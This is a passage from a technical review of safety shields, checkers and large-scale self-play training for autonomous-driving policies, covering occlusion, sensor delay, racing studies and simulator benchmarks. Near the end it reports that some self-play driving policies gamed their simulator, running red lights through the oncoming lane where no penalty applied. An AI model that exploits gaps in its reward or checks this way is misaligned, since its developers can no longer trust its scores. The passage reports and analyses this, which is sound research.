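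Buildings, hedges and parked vans can block the view well short of the sensor's range. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) extends set-based prediction to road users that may be present but hidden from the ego vehicle. Suppose a building hides everything more than 30 metres up the side road. A car just out of sight, travelling at 13.4 metres per second, could reach the junction in 2.2 seconds, less than half the time the ego vehicle needs to enter it. The program then cannot verify the turn until the ego vehicle creeps forward far enough to see more, even if the side road is empty. This problem doesn't arise for a policy that receives every car's position from the simulator, unless the researchers also simulate blocked views.

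Delay also reduces the margin. Camera images take time to process, so the program always sees the traffic as it was a moment ago. If it plans four seconds ahead with information that is 0.3 seconds old, it has to predict 4.3 seconds of movement. At 8 metres per second squared, this increases the spread from 64 to 74 metres in each direction.

A shield that ignores the delay may approve an action that was safe 0.3 seconds ago but no longer is. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis at Graz University of Technology, develops shields resilient to such delays. Like the shield for the toy car, they model safety as a game between the vehicle and its surroundings, but the vehicle learns of each move late. The shield computes every state the situation could have reached since the last observation and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. A longer delay increases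 the number of possible states, so the shield permits fewer actions. Cano Córdoba tested these shields in a small grid world and in CARLA.

His second driving study covers automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself while pedestrians walk nearby. It uses a probabilistic shield with separate models of how the car and a pedestrian move. He compared the shield in simulation with automatic emergency braking, which many cars already have.

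A cautious shield suits a car park because almost all the difficulties described so far are smaller there. At 3 metres per second, a car can stop in 0.4 seconds and 0.6 metres, so the program has to predict only a short time ahead, and a pedestrian cannot go far in that time. An unnecessary stop causes a delay of a few seconds, whereas on a motorway it could cause a crash. Parking is therefore a plausible first use for such a shield on real cars, but success there would be little evidence that it works on faster roads.

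### Why so little training happens on real cars

In the 2018 demonstration *Learning to Drive in a Day*, a car learned to follow its lane along about 250 metres of road using a single camera. It needed a handful of training runs, and the task required no decisions about other traffic.

More complicated tasks need far more training. Isele and colleagues trained each of their networks on 20,000 simulated turns of up to 20 seconds each, or up to 111 hours of driving. On a real road, a safety driver would have to supervise every turn and then drive back to the junction, so they trained in simulation and used the real car only to test the finished policy. The simulator supplied the positions and speeds of other vehicles directly, whereas the car combined data from six lidar sensors and three radars and tracked each vehicle separately.

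The CARLA review by Delavari and colleagues lists safety risks, computing demands and the need for active interaction as the main obstacles to training on real roads. The safety risks increase with speed because crash energy and braking distance both grow with its square. A safety driver also has less time to intervene. During a one-second reaction, the car travels 13 metres at 13.4 metres per second and 36 metres at 36 metres per second.

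A mask or checker could make real-world training safer, but it would have to work from the start, with real sensors and a correct vehicle model. SOAR-Flow's uncrewed vehicle trained with a checker, but only on layouts with one or two obstacles.

### Racing and drifting on empty tracks

Recent studies of racing and drifting suggest that these methods can work at high speed, at least when there is little or no traffic, so speed itself may not be the main limit. In those conditions, the checker needs to predict only the car's own motion, not the range of positions other cars could occupy.

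Zhou and colleagues tested a simulated drifting car that started each run at 16.7 metres per second (60 km/h), on a path that tightened from a radius of 40 metres to one of 20. The policy chose how sharply the car should turn and estimated how much grip the road offered. A checker then corrected the turn if the predicted path strayed too far from the intended one. With the checker, the car stayed 26 per cent closer to the path on average than without it, and the policy needed fewer training runs to perform well. Early in training, however, the car with the checker still drifted so far off the path that the simulator ended the run. The controller that turned each plan into steering and power took an average of 48 of the 50 milliseconds available.

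Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues (2025), in *Drive Fast, Learn Faster*, trained a policy entirely on a real one-tenth-scale car. An ordinary controller drove the car, and the policy adjusted its steering and speed within fixed limits. If the car left the track or pointed too far from the racing line, the program switched the policy off and the ordinary controller steered the car back. The program tolerated only small deviations at first, then allowed larger ones after each clean lap and smaller ones after each departure from the track. After 20 minutes of training, the car lapped up to 11.5 per cent faster than with the best earlier method. It reached more than 6.5 metres per second, compared with 2 to 4.5 in earlier projects that trained on such cars.

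Measured by braking distance in car lengths, 6.5 metres per second in the one-tenth-scale car corresponds to about 21 metres per second (74 km/h) in a full-size car. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car ten times as long brakes within the same number of car lengths when it travels √10, or about 3.2, times as fast. Multiplying the speed by ten, to 65 metres per second, would therefore be misleading. Leaving the track was also an accepted part of training, and would be much more expensive with a full-size car.

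Dallas and colleagues tested one of their learned checkers on a real car with electronically controlled steering and a motor in each wheel. The checker corrected the steering and power while a person tried to race the car round an oval with bends of 12 metres' radius. The car reached 13.5 metres per second on the straights, and the checker slowed it to 9.7 before the bends. Taking such a bend at 9.7 metres per second requires a sideways acceleration of about 7.8 metres per second squared, close to the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road. At 13.5 it would require 15, so the checker had to slow the car before the bend. The car stayed on the track. Each correction took about 3 milliseconds to compute.

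Oh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a checker for human drivers on a simulated Silverstone racing circuit. Training took more than three weeks on one computer. It included several opponents, but each of the 83 participants drove against only one. The participants drove more safely with the checker than without it, and did not feel less in control. The method needs no model of how the car moves, but its safety depends on what the network has learned, and the researchers do not prove that the network is correct.

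| Study | What drove the car | Vehicle | Speed | Other cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Policy with a checker | Simulated car | 16.7 m/s at the start | None |
| Hildisch and colleagues | Policy and an ordinary controller | Real car at 1:10 scale | More than 6.5 m/s | None |
| Dallas and colleagues | Person with a learned checker | Real car | 9.7 to 13.5 m/s | None |
| Oh and colleagues | Person with a learned checker | Simulated racing car | Racing speed | One |

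Only Dallas and colleagues appear to have used a full-size car, though they do not give its dimensions, and a person drove it rather than a learned policy. So none of the four studies shows a learned policy driving a full-size car at high speed. They do show that a checker can handle a car near the limit of its grip, which ordinary driving rarely requires. The only study with another car on the track is also one of the two that use a network to approximate the safe set.

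### Limits that better experiments could remove

Better software cannot remove some of these limits, such as a car's braking distance or the buildings that block its sensors. The range of positions that other cars could reach is also unavoidable if the program assumes nothing about their drivers. Engineers can narrow this range by assuming that drivers obey traffic rules, or by having cars send each other their plans, but the safety guarantee then depends on drivers obeying those rules or on the messages being reliable.

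Faster code and processors would reduce computing time, but an exact calculation for dozens of interacting drivers would still be impossible, because the number of combinations grows much faster than computing power.

Other limits come largely from researchers' habits. CARLA has highways as well as towns, so researchers using it don't have to test at low speeds. Chen and colleagues could have run their highway test at 30 metres per second, although their checker would then have needed to look much further ahead than 0.7 seconds. Highway-env makes it easy to test at 20 to 30 metres per second, but its default highway has no junctions, pedestrians or oncoming traffic. Researchers who keep each simulator's defaults will keep running slow tests in towns and fast tests on simple roads.

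Studies also often give the policy perfect information. CARLA can simulate cameras, lidar and radar, but it can also provide the exact position and speed of every vehicle, which is quicker and makes the results easier to interpret. This is reasonable for studying decision-making alone, but it leaves out the missed detections, hidden cars and delays that use up much of the safety margin at high speed.

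The behaviour of other drivers may be the most important of these choices. Chen and colleagues criticised earlier work on safety checkers for using oversimplified traffic that did not interact with the ego vehicle. Recorded traffic has realistic speeds and gaps, but it does not react to the ego vehicle either. Recordings can therefore make merging look more dangerous than it is and a cautious shield less useful, because a real driver would usually slow down a little for a merging car.

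Simulated drivers who always brake in time can conceal a bad decision by the ego vehicle. Isele and colleagues partly corrected for this by counting how long other cars had to brake during each turn and attributing all of that braking to the ego vehicle. One of their two rewards subtracted 0.1 points for each time step of braking and gave 1 point for completing the turn. A policy could then no longer score well by forcing its way into traffic, even if the simulated drivers prevented every crash.

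## How far do policies trained on reward alone at very large scale get?

Some researchers train policies without masks or checkers and rely instead on an enormous amount of simulated driving. The policy can crash any number of times, because the simulator can generate centuries of experience within days.

### Learning among copies of itself

A policy that learns in traffic needs other drivers to learn with. Recorded drivers cannot react to it, and drivers that follow hand-written rules react in only a few ways. In self-play, copies of the policy drive the other vehicles too. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a policy this way in a simulator called Gigaflow:

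1. The simulator runs 38,400 small worlds at once, places up to 150 road users at random in each, and gives every one a destination.
2. Each road user observes the road and the traffic near it, and the same neural network chooses an action for each of them.
3. The simulator moves everyone forward by 0.3 seconds and works out a separate reward for each road user.
4. After 128 such steps, PPO updates the network from everyone's experience, and all the copies continue with the new version.

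*TerraZero* (2026), which describes another self-play simulator, calls this an automatic curriculum. As the policy improves, so does the traffic around it, and the situations become harder without anyone designing them.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give each road user its own size and reward weights, because a policy trained among copies that all drove alike would learn to deal only with drivers like itself. The collision weight ranges from 0 to 3, so some drivers are penalised little or not at all for crashing, and a few will drive against the traffic. The network receives the weights of the vehicle it controls but not those of the others. Up to 5 per cent of road users occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent brake sharply for no reason.

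A full training run takes a trillion steps, or 1.6 billion kilometres of driving, and finishes in under ten days on eight graphics processors. The researchers estimate a cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, which puts the whole run at under $8,000.

At this scale, computing an action mask would take far more time than it saved by preventing crashes. The German motorway mask needed 5.46 seconds per training step, so a trillion steps at that rate would take about 173,000 years. A mask based on a simpler test would be much faster, but it would still slow down a simulator that processes over a million steps per second.

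Gigaflow discards the roughly 80 per cent of steps in which the action turned out about as well as expected, which more than doubles the training speed. Discarding them is a practical answer to the problem of rare crashes that Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors described, but it works only because the simulator produces many dangerous moments.

### Rewards that work at scale

Large-scale training still needs a reward, and Gigaflow's has nine terms. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, argue for a much simpler one. Their policy does not use self-play, and drives in CARLA among cars that follow fixed rules. At each step it receives

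r = (percentage of the route completed in this step) × (soft penalties) − T

Each soft penalty is a factor between 0 and 1 that falls below 1 when, for example, the car is speeding. A collision or a red-light violation ends the drive and subtracts T = 1 point. A car that crashes halfway along its route loses that point and the 50 points it could still have earned. It still finishes with about 49 points, while a parked car gets none, so this reward would also fail the test that Knox and colleagues applied to older rewards.

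The simple reward works better with large batches of experience per update, which engineers need to use more computers efficiently. Jaeger and colleagues, who designed it, compared it with an older, popular hand-written reward on CARLA's driving score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines route completion with a deduction for each offence. When they raised the batch size from 256 to 1,024, the score rose from 21 to 38 with the simple reward but fell from 34 to 2 with the older one, because the car got stuck in the habit of not driving. A policy trained with the simple reward for 300 million steps, using still larger batches, reached 64.

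*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes DriveRL, a policy whose reward is between these two in complexity. A collision subtracts 1 point, and reaching a goal adds half a point. The rest is a product of six scores for qualities such as comfort, lane position and time to collision, much like the DriveVLM-RL reward. DriveRL trained for 21 hours on 96 graphics processors, in worlds built from 922,703 recorded scenes. The training covered about 52 billion steps, or 330 years of driving.

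### A little human driving

Copies of one policy can develop habits that people do not share. For example, if all of them swerve left when they meet head-on, they avoid one another but may hit a human driver who swerves right. The reward cannot correct this habit because the habit causes no crashes in training.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much human driving it takes to prevent this. Their reward is minimal: 1 point for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. They first train a small "anchor" policy to imitate a few recorded human drives. Then they train the main policy by self-play and add a penalty for differing from the anchor:

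penalty = λ · Σ τ(a) · log( τ(a) / π(a) )

Here τ(a) is the probability that the anchor takes action a, π(a) is the probability that the policy takes it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the anchor waits at a narrow gap 80 per cent of the time and drives on otherwise. If the policy waits 10 per cent of the time, the sum is 1.36. If it waits 70 per cent of the time, the sum is 0.03. The policy is therefore penalised very little for a small departure from human habits, but much more for reversing them.

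Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card and covered about 63 years of simulated driving. The researchers tested the policies in 10,000 unfamiliar nine-second scenes, in which the other road users followed their recorded movements.

| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
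| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and more data brought little further gain. But the policy also left the road more than twice as often, so total failures fell much less than collisions did. An imitation-based policy trained on the full 52 days of recordings had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6 per cent.

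Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) rely much more on human driving in *RAD*. Their policy drives from camera images, so the simulator has to produce realistic pictures. They use 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged blobs fitted to real photographs and can then show it from new angles. They reconstructed many risky moments in dense traffic this way.

The policy first learns to imitate human drivers, then alternates between reinforcement learning and further imitation. Its reward consists of penalties for hitting a moving object, hitting a fixed one, straying too far from the human driver's path and turning too far from that path's direction. Any of these events ends the drive, partly because the images become unreliable afterward. The policy can therefore learn to drive the recorded route more safely, but not to take a very different one.

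### The roads, the speeds and the remaining collisions

The table covers the five policies. nuPlan and Waymax are simulators built from recordings of real traffic, and their scenes last 8 to 15 seconds.

| Study | Roads | Speed | Collisions that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | Eight synthetic road networks in training, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax in tests | Top speeds of 13 to 30 m/s in training | 15 in 1,118 nuPlan scenes, 187 in 44,097 Waymax scenes |
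| Jaeger and colleagues | CARLA towns, nuPlan | 4.6 m/s on average in CARLA, among cars doing up to 22 m/s | 0.36 per km with vehicles and 0.01 with pedestrians in CARLA |
| Gao and colleagues | Reconstructed dense traffic | Other traffic at its recorded speed | A third of the rate of imitation-based policies |
| Cornelisse and colleagues | Recorded scenes from Waymo's cars | Other traffic at its recorded speed | At fault in 0.7% of scenes |
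| *DriveZero* (DriveRL) | nuPlan | Other traffic at recorded speed or under a car-following rule | Roughly 1 to 3% of scenes |

None of these studies demonstrates safe driving at a motorway speed of 36 metres per second. Jaeger and colleagues say they did not consider the problems of fast highways, and one of their policy's two main failings in CARLA is missing motorway exits. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues let some vehicles reach 30 metres per second in training, but 1.6 billion kilometres in 9,500 years of driving averages only about 19 km/h.

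The Gigaflow policy handles a much wider variety of roads and situations than the studies of masks and checkers cover, including roundabouts, junctions without lights, U-turns and blocked roads. Without further training, it beat the best specialised policies on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, although it had never encountered a recorded human driver in training.

### Can scale replace masks and checkers?

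Reward alone is largely enough for training in a simulator. None of these five projects needed a safety guarantee while the policy was learning. The engineers also avoided much of the work that action masks require, such as writing a new safety test for each kind of junction.

Training at very large scale also produces skills that a cautious safety checker would prevent. In one Gigaflow scenario, an accident blocks all but one lane of a highway, and the cars have to merge. After 100 million training steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions but could not merge across several lanes. After 100 billion, every car got through reliably. A safety checker that must assume any driver might close any gap would probably have verified only waiting as safe, as at the crowded Aachen junctions.

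But this merge works because the other drivers make room, and in the simulator those drivers are copies of the same policy. Varying the reward weights makes the policy less dependent on other drivers yielding, though it does not measure how often a real driver would yield.

A policy can score almost as high with far less experience. A version of the policy by Jaeger and colleagues scored 93.1 out of 100 on nuPlan with reactive traffic after a billion steps, while Gigaflow's policy scored 93.8 after a thousand times as many. The two needed similar computing power overall because Gigaflow's simulator is much faster.

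Self-play also made little difference on nuPlan. DriveRL's average score stayed about the same when it controlled up to ten other vehicles during training. The Xiaomi team attributes this to the benchmark's other cars, which follow a simple rule, so skilful interaction does not help. If that is right, nuPlan cannot show whether self-play helps with human drivers. The team still used self-play for the version that drives real cars.

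### A crash rate is only as good as its simulator

In a long test in its own simulator, the Gigaflow policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, which included both collisions and leaving the road. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for American drivers and one crash of any kind per 24,800 kilometres for hired cars in San Francisco.

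The test conditions were favourable. The same policy drove all 50 vehicles in each world, with reward weights that favour safety. The researchers removed the random errors in the vehicles' motion, limited speeds to 20 metres per second and made each vehicle appear 10 centimetres larger on every side.

In CARLA, on a benchmark with long routes and staged hazards, the same policy had about one collision every 10 kilometres. This figure makes the policy look worse than it is, because many of the hazards are nearly impossible to avoid, such as a pedestrian who runs into the road and does not react when the car swerves. Even so, a 300,000-fold difference in crash rate shows that the rate depends on the test conditions as well as the policy.

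The researchers examined every collision in the two benchmarks with recorded traffic. Of the 15 in nuPlan, they attributed nine to faulty starting positions or sensor errors, four to pedestrians who walked into the car and two to other drivers running red lights. Of the 187 in Waymax, they considered only five avoidable and the policy's fault. The researchers were judging a policy they had built themselves, though their judgements may well be right.

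The benchmarks are also too small to demonstrate a low crash rate. The 1,118 nuPlan scenes last less than five hours in total. Even if a policy had no collisions in any of them, its true rate could, at 95 per cent confidence, be as high as 0.27 per cent per scene, or one crash every hour and a half of such driving.

A policy can also learn to exploit mistakes in the simulator. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's approach on a detailed map of Tartu, the Estonian city where the researchers want to use the policy. Their simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane that enters the junction. Some cars learned to pass it in the oncoming lane, where there was no line and so no penalty. This accounted for about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations reviewed in CARLA. Most of the others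 arose because CARLA defines a violation differently.

Their early policies also took sharp bends at speeds no real car could manage, until the researchers limited the tyres' grip. Later policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, whose cars respond differently to the controls, until the researchers varied the strength of steering and acceleration by up to 10 per cent during training. A real car would differ from both simulators in other ways too.

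The Tartu policies scored between 17 and 30 on three CARLA benchmarks, compared with 92 to 99 for Gigaflow. The gap is weak evidence about self-play itself, because the Tartu networks were about a tenth of the size and trained on 57 or 630 years of driving instead of 9,500, on a different map. The better of the two Tartu policies also hit other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow's policy did. Its low scores came mostly from red-light and stop-sign violations and wrong turns, which suggests that avoiding collisions is easier to learn by self-play than traffic rules that the reward describes badly or leaves out.

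Once crashes in Gigaflow had become very rare, programming errors caused many of those that remained, and the team had to watch recordings of crashes to find the errors. Some cars had "left the road" through gaps of less than a millimetre between two lanes on the map. Engineers can find and repair such faults in a simulator, but doing so cannot reveal a danger that the simulator leaves out.

### From the simulator to a real car

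Four of the five policies receive the positions of other vehicles directly, and only Gao and colleagues' works from camera images. Xiaomi's team trained a second policy, also called DriveZero, to imitate DriveRL's planned paths from camera images alone. In a photorealistic simulator it had not trained in, the best version completed 54.5 per cent of its routes on average. That was better than every method it was compared with, but far below what driving on real roads would require.

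The team has also run DriveRL itself on a small fleet of real cars, with ordinary perception software supplying the positions of other vehicles. In a demonstration, it drove through dense traffic on a city street. These drives show that a policy trained without human demonstrations can control a real car, but *DriveZero* gives no crash or takeover rate for them, so they don't show how safely it drives.

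### Adding a checker after training

A policy trained without a safety checker can still use one when driving. DriveRL has an optional step that resembles action replacement. The program draws up to 63 alternatives to the policy's preferred action, simulates the next second for each and estimates the total reward. If an alternative's estimated reward exceeds that of the preferred action by a set margin, the car takes the alternative. This raised the average nuPlan score from 93.0 to 93.6. But the program ranks actions by estimated reward and assumes that other cars keep turning and accelerating as they are now, so it can't guarantee safety. It may replace a safe action with a riskier one that has a higher estimated reward.

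*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) adds a safety checker to a planner that learned by imitating 300 hours of human driving, not by reinforcement learning. The checker is a layer of hand-written rules that tests each planned path, for example for collisions and for whether the car can physically follow it, and substitutes a safer path if the planned one fails. In simulation, the checker reduced collisions by 95 per cent and increased passive behaviour by 29.5 per cent. The combined system also drove a real car in central San Francisco.

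The checker prevented 19 in 20 collisions, but some remained, so its rules were not a hard guarantee in practice. It also made the car noticeably more hesitant. Policies trained by self-play make different mistakes from those trained by imitation, so these figures may not apply to both.

Companies describe similar combinations of learned driving and safety checks. Waymo said in December 2025 that a separate validation layer on board the car checks the paths its learned model generates. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving lorries, says that cooperative habits, such as letting another vehicle merge, arise on their own in self-play, and it also describes a safety layer for its learned driver. These are the companies' own descriptions, not independent measurements, but they suggest that developers with large simulators still see a use for checkers on the road.

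How well a safety checker works with a policy trained at this scale depends on how cautious the checker is. Adding a mask after training worked well on German motorways, but in a dense merge, a checker that requires a hard guarantee of safety could reject the manoeuvres that the policy needed billions of steps to learn. A more permissive checker would let the car merge, but safety would then depend partly on other drivers behaving as they usually do.
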